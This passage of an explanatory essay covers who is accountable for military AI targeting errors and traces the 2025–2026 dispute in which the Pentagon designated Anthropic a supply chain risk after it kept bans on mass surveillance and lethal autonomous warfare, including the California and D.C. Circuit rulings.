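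According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the 2026 presidential memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable for its AI obligations, including preventing unauthorized surveillance. A clear rule prevents people from shifting blame to one another, but it can also put all the blame on the person closest to the strike. Davidovic cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

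It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could know and change. In the clinic case, the developer should answer for hiding the winter error rate, the agency for not marking the record as old, and the analyst for not taking a minute to open the image. The commander should answer for approving strikes on summaries alone, and for any deadline that left the analyst no time to open the image. Disciplinary rules and contracts can assign these duties beforehand. Without a log, however, the army might never find out which of these failures mattered.

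### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's answer

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests how far a supplier can limit military use through its contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

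Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The company said the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

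The Pentagon worries that a model might refuse a task during an operation. Thayer (2026) defends this view for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The presidential memorandum similarly calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

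How real the danger is depends on whether the limit comes from a usage policy or from the model's training. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, which an officer can decide to break, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's promise. Training can make the model itself refuse a request, and an officer can't simply decide to override that refusal. Some of this training also applies to the military version.

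The two courts applied different laws and assessed the risk differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. She noted that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to compel the company to provide its services because they were essential to national security, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that Anthropic did not meet that definition.

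On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation and that bad intent isn't necessary, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

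Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

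Neither of the two disputed limits would have prevented Claude from being used for target lists that people approve. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was roughly the same as the one in Directive 3000.09, and its terms expressly allowed intelligence analysis. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions on 20 November, saying in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Such a ban would affect information agents directly, but the California court's account of the Pentagon terms includes only the two limits, and it is unclear which terms Michael meant.

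The Pentagon's January strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Suppliers that accept it leave the law as the only limit on use, and the law has few specific rules for software that informs a strike. Winning in court would give Anthropic little control over those limits, since Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor.
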